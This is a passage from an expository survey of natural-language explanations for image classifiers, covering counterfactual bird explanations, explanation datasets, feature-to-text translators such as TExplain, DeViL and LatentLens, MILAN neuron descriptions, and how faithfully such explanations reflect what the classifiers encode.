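A cardinal and a scarlet tanager are both red, so a reader may want to know why a bird was labeled one and not the other. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that produces sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." The researchers had no human examples to train on, because people describing a bird rarely list what it lacks, and collecting a reason against every other species would be a huge task.

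To build the sentence, their system first picks the rival species by finding the photograph of another species whose features in the bird classifier are closest to those of the original photograph. It then runs the 2016 explainer on photographs of the rival and extracts the attribute phrases, which for a scarlet tanager might include "red bird" and "black wings". The phrase critic scores each phrase against the original photograph. "Red bird" fits the cardinal and scores high, while "black wings" doesn't fit and scores low. The system takes the lowest-scoring phrase, negates it by a fixed rule and adds it to the opening "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because".

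The attribute should be absent from the photograph, so the researchers counted how often it appeared in human descriptions of the photograph. It appeared in 16.26% of cases when they chose a phrase at random from the rival's list, and in 7.37% when the critic chose the phrase. The true error rate may be higher, because a bird can have a mark that nobody mentioned. In a second test, they added the attribute to the ordinary explanation as if the bird had it. The accuracy of the classifier that guesses species from sentences fell from 54.38% to 36.62%. A randomly chosen phrase lowered it to 39.54%, so the critic's choice added little on this measure.

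These sentences can help when an ordinary explanation isn't specific enough. For example, the explainer described a blue-winged warbler as a yellow bird with a black wing and a black pointed beak, which would also fit the common yellowthroat in the comparison photograph. Adding that the bird has no black face distinguishes it from the yellowthroat.

The word "counterfactual" suggests a claim about what the classifier would have done if the bird had looked different, but the system never tests such a claim. Hendricks and colleagues considered changing the colour of a wing in the photograph to see whether the label changed, but found realistic edits too difficult at the time. They state that their text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. "It does not have black wings" describes a difference between cardinals and tanagers, but giving the cardinal black wings might not change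 the label.

### Asking people for reasons

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected reasons rather than descriptions. Their VQA-X dataset contains 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about 28,180 everyday photographs. The researchers favoured questions that only people aged nine or over could answer, because easier questions, such as why a banana is yellow, leave little to explain. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. Their other dataset, ACT-X, contains 54,090 explanations for 18,030 photographs of 397 activities. Workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", using at least ten words and avoiding the name of the activity. For some photographs in both datasets, workers also outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

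Park's system answers first and explains afterwards. The explaining part combines the image, the question and the answer, and gives each cell of a 14 × 14 grid a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. It averages the image features using these weights, and an LSTM writes a reason from the result. The weights also form an attention map, which serves as a map of the evidence. The system learns the weights from the written reasons, without the workers' outlines, because giving weight to the right cells makes the words easier to predict.

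Judges compared the system's reasons with human ones for 1,000 correctly answered items from each dataset. They rated the system's reason as equal or better in 45.1% of cases on VQA-X and 38.2% on ACT-X. When the researchers trained the same system on ordinary descriptions, the figures dropped to 34.5% and 22.9%. The 2016 method, also trained on descriptions, reached 17.4% on ACT-X. Training on human-written reasons therefore makes a system sound much more like a person giving a reason than training on descriptions does.

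The explanation depends heavily on the answer it has to justify. On ACT-X, the CIDEr score, which measures resemblance to human reasons, was 58.7 when the explaining part received the correct activity but only 22.0 when it received the system's own prediction. In one case, the system mistook a man painting the inside of a house for someone vacuuming, and wrote that he was pushing a vacuum cleaner. Such mistakes in an explanation can help people detect a wrong prediction, whatever caused it. People who saw the photograph, the correct activity and the system's explanation, but not its prediction, were 80.5% accurate at judging whether the prediction was right, compared with 51.5% without an explanation.

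The attention maps raise a harder problem, because the map used to write the explanation can differ from the map used to choose the answer. Park and colleagues compared both with regions that workers had outlined, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. On ACT-X, the explanation map scored 0.39, while the map used to choose the activity scored 0.01. They present this as a gain from learning to write reasons, but it also means that the system pointed to the evidence a person would cite after choosing its answer with a quite different weighting of the image. Attention maps are an imperfect record of what affects an answer, so this does not prove that the cited evidence went unused. It does show that an explanation can agree more closely with people without being more faithful. The researchers themselves compare the system to a person explaining what someone else did.

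### Present in the picture but unused

A successful grounding check establishes that an attribute is in the picture, but that attribute may have had little or no effect on the classifier's decision. Suppose the classifier prefers "cardinal" over the next species by 3.5 points, 2 for red plumage and 1.5 for the crest, and the beak counts for nothing. If someone paints the beak black in the photograph, the score and the label stay the same. Yet "red beak" was true of the original photograph and is typical of the species, and the grounding model could draw a rectangle around it. The phrase critic could not detect that the beak was irrelevant to the decision, because it receives phrases, image regions and matching scores but none of the classifier's weights or logits.

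Wu and Mooney (2018) made this objection to both the phrase critic and Park's system in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*. They wanted explanations to mention objects that had influenced the answer. For each human explanation in VQA-X, they used gradients to estimate which objects in the image contributed most to the answer and which contributed most to the explanation's words. They trained only on explanations for which the two sets were similar. In their example, the answering network relied mainly on a surfer, so they rejected an explanation that was mostly about the waves, even though the waves were clearly visible. They could not trace about 30% of the human explanations to the objects behind the answer, but they note that some of these may have failed because their explainer had not learned to connect the words with the right objects.

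In 2018, the bird researchers found it too hard to alter the evidence in an image, but image editors have since made this practical. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model for an answer and an explanation, edit the evidence it cites, and ask again. One model identified a racket and cited its strings. After the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded consistently in about 60% of tests. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, but they do not take a pass as proof that it describes what happened inside the model.

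## Translating what a frozen classifier has encoded

A sentence can be true of a photograph without describing anything the classifier's features encode. To find out what the features contain, researchers have therefore treated explanation as a kind of translation. They freeze both the classifier and a language model, and use image-caption pairs to train only a translator, which converts the features into a form the language model accepts.

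The language model receives the classifier's features but never the photograph, so a correct statement that the bird is yellow suggests that the features encode its color. But the language model, or the translator in front of it, can also produce "yellow" when the features don't encode the color.

### Sentences from internal activations

*InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) is a forerunner of these systems. Barratt assumed that a network's internal activations contain its reasoning. Barratt first trained a classifier and froze it, then joined the activations of all its layers into one vector as input to an LSTM. The LSTM was trained from scratch on bird captions that Reed and colleagues had collected.

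The best version, whose classifier had two hidden layers, scored 37.9 on METEOR, while an explainer that received only the 8,192 image features scored 32.2. Barratt took results like these as substantial evidence that the activations represent the reasoning behind the label. But an explainer that received only the classifier's probabilities for the 200 species scored 35.0, so about half of the gain was possible without any internal features. Barratt suspected that this explainer had memorised the best sentence for each species, much like the definition model of Hendricks and colleagues.

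### A thousand sentences about one picture

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-layer network, the translator, to connect a frozen classifier to a frozen language model that could already write. The classifier is a vision transformer that cuts a 384 × 384 pixel image into 576 patches and computes 768 features for each patch, plus 768 for one additional position. The translator takes all 443,136 features from the classifier's penultimate layer and passes its output to the language model, a version of BERT, which writes the sentences.

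In a standard vision transformer, the final layer computes the label from the additional position alone. If this classifier follows that design, the sentences can draw on patch features that no longer affect the label.

The translator was trained on 14 million image-caption pairs. People wrote some of the captions specifically to describe the images, and many others came from text on the web. The last stage of training used only COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions.

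Because any one sentence may contain an accidental detail, Taghanaki and colleagues sample 1,000 sentences of 20 to 30 words for each picture. The system draws each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 0.95. They then count the words, drop the rare ones and display the rest as a word cloud. They argue that this reduces the effect of invented details, since a frequent word must appear in most of the sentences. That is reasonable for random errors, but if the language model tends to add "water" whenever it has written "fish", sampling more sentences will only repeat the mistake.

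### Testing the word counts

In one test, the researchers used pictures in which a piece of the background covers the main object. They looked at cases where the classifier gave the same label with and without the object, which suggests that it had learned to rely on the surroundings. For a steam locomotive, the frequent words included "smoke", "train" and "track", which the researchers describe as shortcuts the classifier uses. The unchanged label is good evidence that the background was sufficient. The words are weaker evidence of which parts of the background the classifier used, because an ordinary captioner would probably also mention tracks in a picture of tracks, and the researchers did not remove the tracks to see whether the label changed.

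Human raters then counted how many of the ten most frequent words matched each picture and judged whether the top word was relevant to the classifier's label. Taghanaki and colleagues report that the raters consistently found matching words and that the top word was often relevant to the label. A competent captioner with no access to the classifier could do well on both tests.

The paper's most precise number comes from a test on Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text rather than classifying them. The team applied their method to the internal numbers from which the program produces each picture, then compared the resulting text with captions that BLIP, a captioning model, wrote for the finished pictures. Across 26 object categories, the average cosine similarity between the two sets of text was 0.845, where 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction.

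The paper gives no figure for mismatched text, such as explanations of kitchens compared with captions of buses, so it is hard to know how good 0.845 is. Shared wording could account for part of it, since the team used COCO captions as the prompts for the pictures and the translator had finished its training on COCO.

The Waterbirds experiment used the composite pictures described earlier, in which the background usually predicts the type of bird. In the sentences for training pictures of waterbirds, "water" was much more prominent than "bird". In those for the test pictures, where many waterbirds appear on land, the two words were more balanced, and "grass", "tree" and "branch" also appeared. This shift could occur because the features encode the background, or simply because the sentences describe different pictures.

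Taghanaki and colleagues then used the words to repair the classifier. They selected training pictures whose most frequent word was not "bird" (29% of the total in the paper's text, 26% in its table), covered the region matching that word, and trained the classifier further on the altered pictures. Accuracy on what the paper calls the worst group rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, while covering random regions raised it only to 91.7%. MaskTune, an earlier method that uses no words and alters every training picture, reached 95.2%. Results varied by several points over three runs, so the small lead over MaskTune means little. The words helped find a useful subset of pictures, though a captioner might have found much the same subset by detecting water.

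### Describing one layer and one location

DeViL, by Dani and colleagues, is more ambitious because it can describe what a chosen layer of the classifier has encoded at a chosen place in the picture. In principle, a user could ask what a middle layer has encoded at the corner of a photograph.

The translator is a transformer that receives the features together with ten prefix tokens, which are learned vectors that stand in for words at the start of a text. It adjusts these vectors to suit the features and passes them to a frozen language model, OPT-125M, which continues with a sentence as if the prefix were an ordinary prompt. The translator has 88 million trained weights, compared with 125 million fixed ones in the language model, so calling it small is a little misleading. It has enough capacity to learn what people usually write in captions.

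The training data are about 3 million image-caption pairs from the web. Each caption describes a whole picture, not a particular layer or location, so during training the system averages each layer's features over the picture and gives the translator the averages from several layers together. When a user later asks about one location in one layer, the translator receives a very different kind of input from what it was trained on.

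To narrow this gap, Dani and colleagues randomly leave out whole locations before averaging, and also leave out whole layers, each with a probability of 0.5. They tested the effect on a vision transformer trained as part of CLIP:

| Training | CIDEr, last layer only | CIDEr, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| Dropout of layers | 73.7 | 83.3 |
| Dropout of layers and locations | 75.9 | 86.3 |

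Without dropout, the text scored 4.7 and was almost useless, even though the classifier, the pictures and the last-layer features were the same in all three cases. The features contained the information, but the translator had never learned to read that layer by itself. So if a translator's text leaves something out, that is only weak evidence that the features don't encode it.

The ablation also leaves the descriptions of single places largely untested, because it averages the last layer over the whole picture. With three layers, dropout leaves exactly one of them in 3/7 of training cases, so the translator often trains on a single layer. But if each of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 grid drops out independently, the chance that only one remains is 49/2⁴⁹, or less than one in ten trillion, so the translator practically never trains on the kind of input that a single place provides.

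DeViL can also produce a heat map for any word. For each location in the image, it computes the probability that the language model would write the word given the features there, and displays high probabilities as bright areas. In one picture of zebras, the map for "zebra" is bright when made from a late layer's features, and the map for "pattern" is bright when made from an earlier layer's.

Some of these maps are better evidence for the translation view than the captions are. In a photograph that contains the written word "pizza", the map for "pizza" lights up for classifiers from CLIP but not for a ResNet-50 trained only on labelled pictures. Dani and colleagues used the same language model and captions for both, so the difference probably comes from the classifiers. They also compared their maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the areas that affect a label. When they removed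 or restored pixels in the order given by each map and measured the class probability, Grad-CAM did better in five of six comparisons, so DeViL's maps are a less reliable guide to what the classifier uses.

With other training data, the same system can describe single neurons.

### Why "water" appears in descriptions of fish

When Taghanaki and colleagues combined the sentences for a whole category of fish pictures, "water" was more prominent than the fish. They concluded that the classifier probably relies on such shortcuts. "Man" was also frequent, but they took this as a sign that the dataset contains many photographs of people showing off their catch. Both interpretations may be right, but the word counts don't justify treating "water" as evidence about the classifier and "man" as evidence about the photographs.

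Counting how often an explainer mentions water across all fish pictures can't show whether the classifier encodes a fish's surroundings. Suppose that 60% of fish pictures are underwater and the rest show fish on plates or in people's hands. People mention water in 90% of captions for the underwater pictures and in 10% of the others, or 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% overall. An explainer can match both rates if its classifier encodes the surroundings as well as the fish. If the classifier encodes nothing about the surroundings, the explainer minimizes the caption loss by mentioning water 58% of the time for every fish picture, which gives the same overall count.

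| What the features encode | "Water", underwater fish | "Water", other fish | "Water", all fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and surroundings | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Fish only | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The word cloud for the whole fish category would show "water" at the same size whether or not the features contain information about water. Only a comparison between pictures can distinguish the two cases. If the word appears more often for fish that are actually in water, the features must contain something about it.

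Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, call the problem "LM runoff". A language model that recognises a beach may write about building a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text, even if the features carried nothing about a sandcastle. *Generating captions without looking beyond objects* (2016) describes a system designed to show how much language can supply by itself. The system learned to turn a list of nouns into a full caption without any image, from examples such as "plate food table woman" paired with a sentence about a woman sitting at a table eating. It can supply "sitting" and "eating" from the nouns alone.

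Some of DeViL's descriptions include details that no feature of an image classifier could encode. DeViL describes one motorcycle as "the most popular motorcycle in the world", and its text for a cat watching television reports what the cat's owner said. It also describes animals and plants as "biological species", a phrase that comes more from the caption collection than from the classifier, because the collection's compilers had replaced many specific names with general terms.

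An explainer can also miss information in the features if captions rarely mention it. A CLIP classifier was 44% confident that a dog was an American Staffordshire terrier, but DeViL described it only as a dog. Dani and colleagues attribute this failure to the explainer, because the captions rarely name specific breeds.

### Caption scores and faithfulness

With DeViL, Dani and colleagues obtained a CIDEr score of 65.73 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 86.29 for the CLIP vision transformer. The CLIP features probably contain more of what people describe, but the score also depends on the language model that writes the descriptions. When the team replaced OPT with GPT-2 and used a smaller translator, the score for the same CLIP transformer fell to 76.55, a drop nearly half as large as the difference between the two classifiers.

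A captioning model's score can rise even as it invents more objects. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied captioning models before and after extra training that rewards a high CIDEr score. For one model, the score rose from 129.3 to 140.4, while the share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture rose from 10.0% to 10.9%. On pictures with unfamiliar objects, the score rose from 83.1 to 87.5, and the share of captions with invented objects rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. One caption described a rubbish container with a face painted on it as a container with a picture of a dog.

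In the strongest model, however, the same training reduced invention on familiar pictures from 8.9% to 8.1%, though it increased it on unfamiliar ones. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) had already reported that models with the best standard scores did not always invent less, and that models that invented more tended to make mistakes a language model would make.

An explainer's translation has to match the classifier's features, even when those features misrepresent the picture. If the classifier encodes a wolf as a dog, a faithful translation should use the word "dog", but CIDEr will penalise it because people wrote "wolf" in the reference captions. An explainer that guessed "wolf" from the snow in the background would score higher.

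### Controls for caption habits

One control is to shuffle the features, giving the explainer those of a different picture, and measure how much harder the original caption becomes to predict. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports this test on models that learn from both text and images. Of 50,000 captions from the training data, at least 98.6% were harder to predict with shuffled features. Setting all the features to zero is a less clean test, since the loss may rise only because the model was never trained on such an input.

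Testing whole captions gives little evidence about whether the features encode water. A caption would become harder to predict even if the features supplied only the word "fish" and the rest came from learned patterns of language. A more specific test would swap the features of a fish underwater with those of a fish on a plate and check whether the word "water" moves with them. In the example above, the word would move for the first classifier but not for the second.

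Another control replaces the trained classifier with an untrained one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as a standard check on methods that assign importance to parts of an input. If the explanation hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, it does not explain the network. A related check trains the network on scrambled labels. Passing these checks is necessary but does not prove that an explanation is informative.

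Merullo and colleagues ran the untrained control on a system much like DeViL. They froze an image network and a language model with 6 billion weights, and trained only a linear layer between them. They tested the system on writing captions and on answering questions about pictures, giving it four worked examples before the questions. They also tested a language model on the questions without the images.

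| Source of the features | CIDEr on COCO | Captions naming the right animal | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| ResNet trained on labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT, trained on images only | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| Untrained ResNet | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |

The captions strongly support the translation view. Training the ResNet raised the share of captions that named the right animal from 0.4% to 43%, and skill at writing captions could not have done that without informative features. But the language model alone answered the questions almost as well as the one with a trained ResNet, so a correct answer is poor evidence of what the features encode.

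Errors in the captions can also show what the features encode. When captions based on BEIT misidentified an animal, that animal shared on average 62% of its listed properties, such as stripes or claws, with the one they most often confused it with. BEIT's features seem to encode what an animal looks like better than which kind it is. Merullo and colleagues checked this by training linear probes on the same features, and the probes also had more trouble with fine categories for BEIT than for CLIP or the ResNet. This agreement is useful evidence because a probe has no language model to supply a likely word.

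The TExplain and DeViL papers apply none of the three controls, although both cite the 2018 study that introduced the random-weights check. Dani and colleagues compared several trained classifiers, which shows that the text varies with the classifier but not how much of it would stay the same without a trained one. Taghanaki and colleagues end by encouraging more checks that the language model's biases do not affect the explanation. Barratt's explainer that read only class probabilities comes closest to a control for language habits, and its high score suggests that an explainer may score well by relying on those habits.

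### Newer translators

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) keeps the frozen image network, frozen language model and three-layer translator, but looks up words instead of generating them. It first runs nearly 3 million short descriptions through the language model and stores the vector computed for each word in context. To interpret one patch of a picture, it finds the stored vectors closest to the patch's own. A patch of a clock tower may return "clocks" from the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks". On average across 15 models, an AI judge found that at least one of the five closest words suited the picture for 68% of patches, compared with 32% and 24% for two older methods.

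Looking words up prevents the language model from adding a sandcastle to a beach by association, but the translator still influences which words come up. When the same researchers retrained the translator from a different random starting point, only about half of the five closest words stayed the same, although the new words had similar meanings. They then trained it to help the language model answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture. None of the original words remained, and the share of interpretable patches fell from 72% to 38%.

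The image network was frozen throughout, so its features had not changed. This is the clearest evidence against treating a translation as a direct view of what a classifier encodes. The general meaning may be fairly stable across translators trained on captions, but the wording depends on what the translator learned to do. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge they have not studied whether their interpretations affect what the model does.

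Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that DeViL and the system by Merullo and colleagues are trained to output what annotators want the features to describe. Their claim that this alters the classifier's reasoning is too strong, since the classifier stays frozen, but the training does ignore the classifier's output.

Their alternative uses no captions. A translator maps the features into the space of a frozen text encoder, which also holds a vector for each class name. Training adjusts the translator until the similarities between a picture and the class names reproduce the classifier's own probabilities:

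loss = −Σ *o*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

Here *o*ᵢ is the probability that the original classifier gives class *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability computed from the similarities. If the classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 80%, the translator learns to reproduce that 80%, whether or not the picture shows a goldfish. For a ResNet-50, the translated version was 75.80% accurate, against 76.13% for the original. The team can then compare a picture with any of 20,000 common English words.

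This ties the translation to the classifier's decisions more closely than captions do, but "water" remains a problem. Sammani and colleagues explain that words such as "freshwater", "fins" and "orange" may lie near "goldfish" in the text encoder's space. A picture that the translator places near "goldfish" will therefore also be near "freshwater", even if the classifier encodes nothing about water. These associations come from the text encoder's training text rather than from the habits of people who write captions.

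De Senneville and colleagues try to measure and remove such habits in vision-language models. They approximate the language part of the model with a linear formula that scores each word as a fixed amount plus an amount that depends on the picture. The fixed part made "gray" about 49 times as probable as "silver" as an answer to a question about colour. When they removed it, unsuitable words such as "taxi" appeared as answers to a colour question. The researchers therefore use the fixed part only to select 200 plausible answers, then choose among them using the part that depends on the picture. With 16 pictures for estimation, the method chose the right colour among four in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary probe. The method requires a model with its own language part, which a plain image classifier lacks.

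*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes a method that uses pictures instead of words. It reconstructs images from the features of a frozen image network to show what information they retain. A reconstructed image could show a texture or shape that no caption would mention, though the biases of the network that generates it may also affect the result.

According to *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, a translation of the whole feature vector captures whatever is visually dominant, which may not be what decided the label. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a system that uses only the classifier's output probabilities, not its features. It repeatedly revises a text prompt for an image generator to find pictures that the classifier assigns to a given class with high confidence. For "daisy", this showed that the classifier focused on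 the surrounding vegetation rather than the form of the flower.

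## Describing single neurons from human-written labels

For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) paid people to describe what individual parts of a classifier respond to. Ordinary image captions lack this information because they describe whole photographs. The paper's method, MILAN, gives a single neuron a label such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". The label is meant to describe the neuron's behavior across all the pictures the network receives, so it doesn't explain any one decision.

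Earlier methods chose a neuron's label from a fixed list. Network Dissection, published in 2017, compares the places where a neuron is active with outlines of known objects and materials, and picks the concept that overlaps most. It can't label a neuron with a concept missing from its list, such as splashes of water.

### From a neuron to a set of descriptions

A neuron in a convolutional network applies the same pattern detector at every position in a picture, so its output is a map of activations. MILAN runs the network on a large collection of pictures and keeps the 15 that activate the neuron most. It then highlights the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile. These highlighted pictures, called the exemplar set *E*, represent the neuron in all later steps.

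Online workers looked at each set and wrote one sentence summarising everything in the highlighted regions, which they were told might show several different things. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, which gave some 60,000 descriptions. Four of the networks classified images, two generated them, and one was a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images.

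Annotators often disagreed about what the regions had in common. For one neuron, the three descriptions were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses vectors from a language model to compare the meanings of two sentences. The average score between annotators ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network.

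The team then trained a captioner on these descriptions. It estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe the regions *E* with the phrase *d*. The captioner gets its picture features from a frozen ResNet-101, whichever network the neuron belongs to. The target network only determines which pictures and regions the captioner receives. This makes MILAN easy to apply to new networks, but it also means that MILAN describes a set of pictures and, unlike TExplain and DeViL, does not take the target's features as direct input.

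### Why "splashes of water" can beat "objects"

The most probable phrase is often a bland one, because "objects" fits almost any set of regions. MILAN therefore uses a second network, a small language model trained only on the text of the descriptions. It estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that people would use the phrase for any neuron at all. The pointwise mutual information between phrase and regions is

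pmi(*d*; *E*) = ln *p*(*d* | *E*) − ln *p*(*d*)

which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the regions make the phrase.

Suppose the highlighted regions show water splashing around swimmers and boats, and the two networks give these probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability given the regions | Probability for any neuron | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
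| splashes of water | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 | 5.30 |

The captioner alone would choose "objects", which is three times as probable. PMI ranks "splashes of water" higher because people rarely use that phrase unless the regions show splashing water.

Plain PMI also penalises ordinary words such as "the", which leads to awkward text. MILAN therefore reduces the penalty by a factor λ:

wpmi(*d*) = ln *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ ln *p*(*d*)

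Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and apply the formula only to 50 candidates to which the captioner assigns a high probability. In the example, "splashes of water" now scores −2.07 and "objects" −2.21, so MILAN still returns the more specific phrase. If the probability of "splashes of water" given the regions had been 0.01, MILAN would have returned "objects".

### Agreement with people

To test MILAN on unfamiliar networks, the researchers trained it on the descriptions for six networks and compared its output with the human descriptions for the seventh. On the four classifiers, its BERTScores ranged from 0.31 to 0.38. The captioner without PMI scored between 0.27 and 0.34, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25.

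These scores are higher than the annotators' agreement with one another, but they don't show that MILAN described the neurons more accurately. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. They may have scored higher because a short, typical phrase can resemble several people's descriptions at once.

MILAN also transferred between network designs, though its scores dropped somewhat. It scored 0.28 on ResNet-152 after training only on AlexNet, an older classifier design, and 0.35 on AlexNet after training only on ResNet-152. Training on convolutional networks gave 0.34 on the vision transformer. The weakest transfer, from image generators to classifiers, gave 0.27. MILAN sometimes made odd mistakes on unfamiliar material, such as calling brass instruments "noodle dishes". Hernandez and colleagues present these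 tests as a sanity check, not as evidence that the descriptions are useful.

Dani and colleagues trained DeViL, their translator for a classifier's layers, on the same descriptions. Its BERTScore averaged 0.382 over 13 tests of this kind, against 0.362 for MILAN. They regard this as support for their goal of faithfully decoding a network's features. But ClipCap, an ordinary captioning system, scored 0.381 after the same training. DeViL also took its features from a separate image network, as MILAN does, so this experiment shows that it can describe highlighted regions much as people do, but does not test whether it can read the network that contains the neuron.

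### Analysing, auditing and editing a network

In their first application, Hernandez and colleagues used the descriptions to study which neurons matter most. They described the neurons of a ResNet-18 and ranked them by properties of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives. They then switched the neurons off in that order, 2% at a time, and measured the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions than when they chose at random. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". Part of this difference may come from the neurons' positions, because adjectives were most common in early layers, and switching off neurons there affects all later layers.

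The second application was an audit of networks trained on pictures in which faces had been blurred to protect people's privacy. The team wanted to know whether such networks still learn to detect faces. They ran MILAN on 12 of them and on their counterparts trained on ordinary pictures, then inspected by hand every neuron whose description mentioned a face, head, nose, eyes or mouth. They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary networks and 142 in the networks trained on blurred faces. Several of the 142 responded mainly to women's faces or Asian faces. The manual check makes these findings fairly solid, although the search would have missed any face neuron that MILAN described in other words.

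For the third application, the researchers built a classifier with a known fault. They took 1,000 training pictures for each of ten classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half of them. In the test pictures, the name in the corner was random and usually wrong. The classifier was 58.8% accurate on these pictures and 69.9% accurate on pictures without misleading text.

MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The researchers ranked these 300 by how much ordinary accuracy fell when they removed each one, then began removing them, starting with the least important. Removing 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the loss. When they ranked all the neurons the same way, ignoring the descriptions, the gain was less than one point.

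They chose the number 13 by looking at the results on the misleading pictures, which an engineer would not normally have. A rule based only on ordinary validation pictures would have removed eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

This experiment is better evidence for the descriptions than a high BERTScore. MILAN and the annotators describe the same 15 pictures, so they can agree while both are wrong about the neuron. The editing experiment changes the network and measures its decisions on other pictures. If the neurons labelled "text" had nothing to do with text, removing them should not have helped more than removing other unimportant neurons. But this is evidence about the group of neurons, and the result would probably have been the same if some individual descriptions had been wrong. A closer control would have been to remove neurons from a random group of 300.

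### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call neurons with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. MILAN can describe these neurons in principle, because its annotators could list several things, but a short description may include only one meaning. For example, people described one neuron as detecting dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description omitted cupcakes.

Hernandez and colleagues also showed how such a neuron can mislead a classifier. MILAN's description of one neuron mentioned animals and vehicles, and the neuron strongly influenced the scores for "amphibian" and "jeep". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the classifier labelled the picture "amphibian". A description that mentioned only animals would not have suggested this error.

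Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, looked for polysemantic neurons in a ResNet-50. They collected the 50 image patches that most activated each neuron, sorted them into two to five clusters by their CLIP vectors, and scored how distinct the clusters were. Neurons in the last block of layers scored much higher than those in the block before it. One part of the score is doubtful, since it compares the clusters with those found after rotating all the vectors, and rotation doesn't change the distances between them. Their intervention is more convincing, because they replaced the most activating patch of a picture and found that the neuron's activation rose more when the new patch matched one of the neuron's clusters than when it was random or unrelated.

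Some methods describe these neurons with logical formulas such as "cat OR dog". There are too many possible formulas to try, so the usual search extends only the most promising ones. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of the permitted kind. Where concepts overlapped, the usual search missed the best formula 10% to 40% of the time. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a layer's activity into features, hoping that each has a single meaning.

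### What the most activating pictures leave out

The 15 pictures that activate the neuron most strongly make up 0.03% of a collection of 50,000. They show what the neuron responds to most, but not what activates it moderately or which similar pictures leave it inactive.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how a common test can miss that a description is too broad. In its example, a neuron responds only to pets. Six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. Someone who sees only those three pictures will agree that "animal" describes them, just as "pet" does. This test measures recall, the share of activating pictures that fit the description. Another measure, intersection over union, divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number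 that do either. It gives "pet" a score of 3/3 = 1 and "animal" a score of 3/6 = 0.5.

The researchers tested 18 such measures on neurons with known concepts. They made the correct concept too narrow by deleting half of its labels, or too broad by adding as many random labels as it already had. A good measure should score both altered concepts lower than the correct one. Recall never fell when the concept became too broad. Only five measures passed both tests, including intersection over union and the ordinary correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept.

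Having several annotators doesn't solve this problem. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. If only the grass is highlighted, all three annotators may write "grass". That label would fit the highlighted regions but miss that the neuron responds only when animals are nearby, and only pictures of grass without animals would reveal the mistake.

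*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a medical example of the same danger. In a hypothetical chest X-ray classifier, a neuron labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. A doctor who relied on this label might choose a harmful treatment.

They also propose a way to measure how much a label depends on the choice of pictures. The method draws 100 new samples from the original collection, allowing repeats, and labels the neuron again for each sample. It then lists the labels, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A long list means the label is unstable. A short list is less informative, because if every X-ray with lung opacity also carries the hospital's marking, resampling the same X-rays will keep producing the same wrong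 label.

### Recent tests of automatic descriptions

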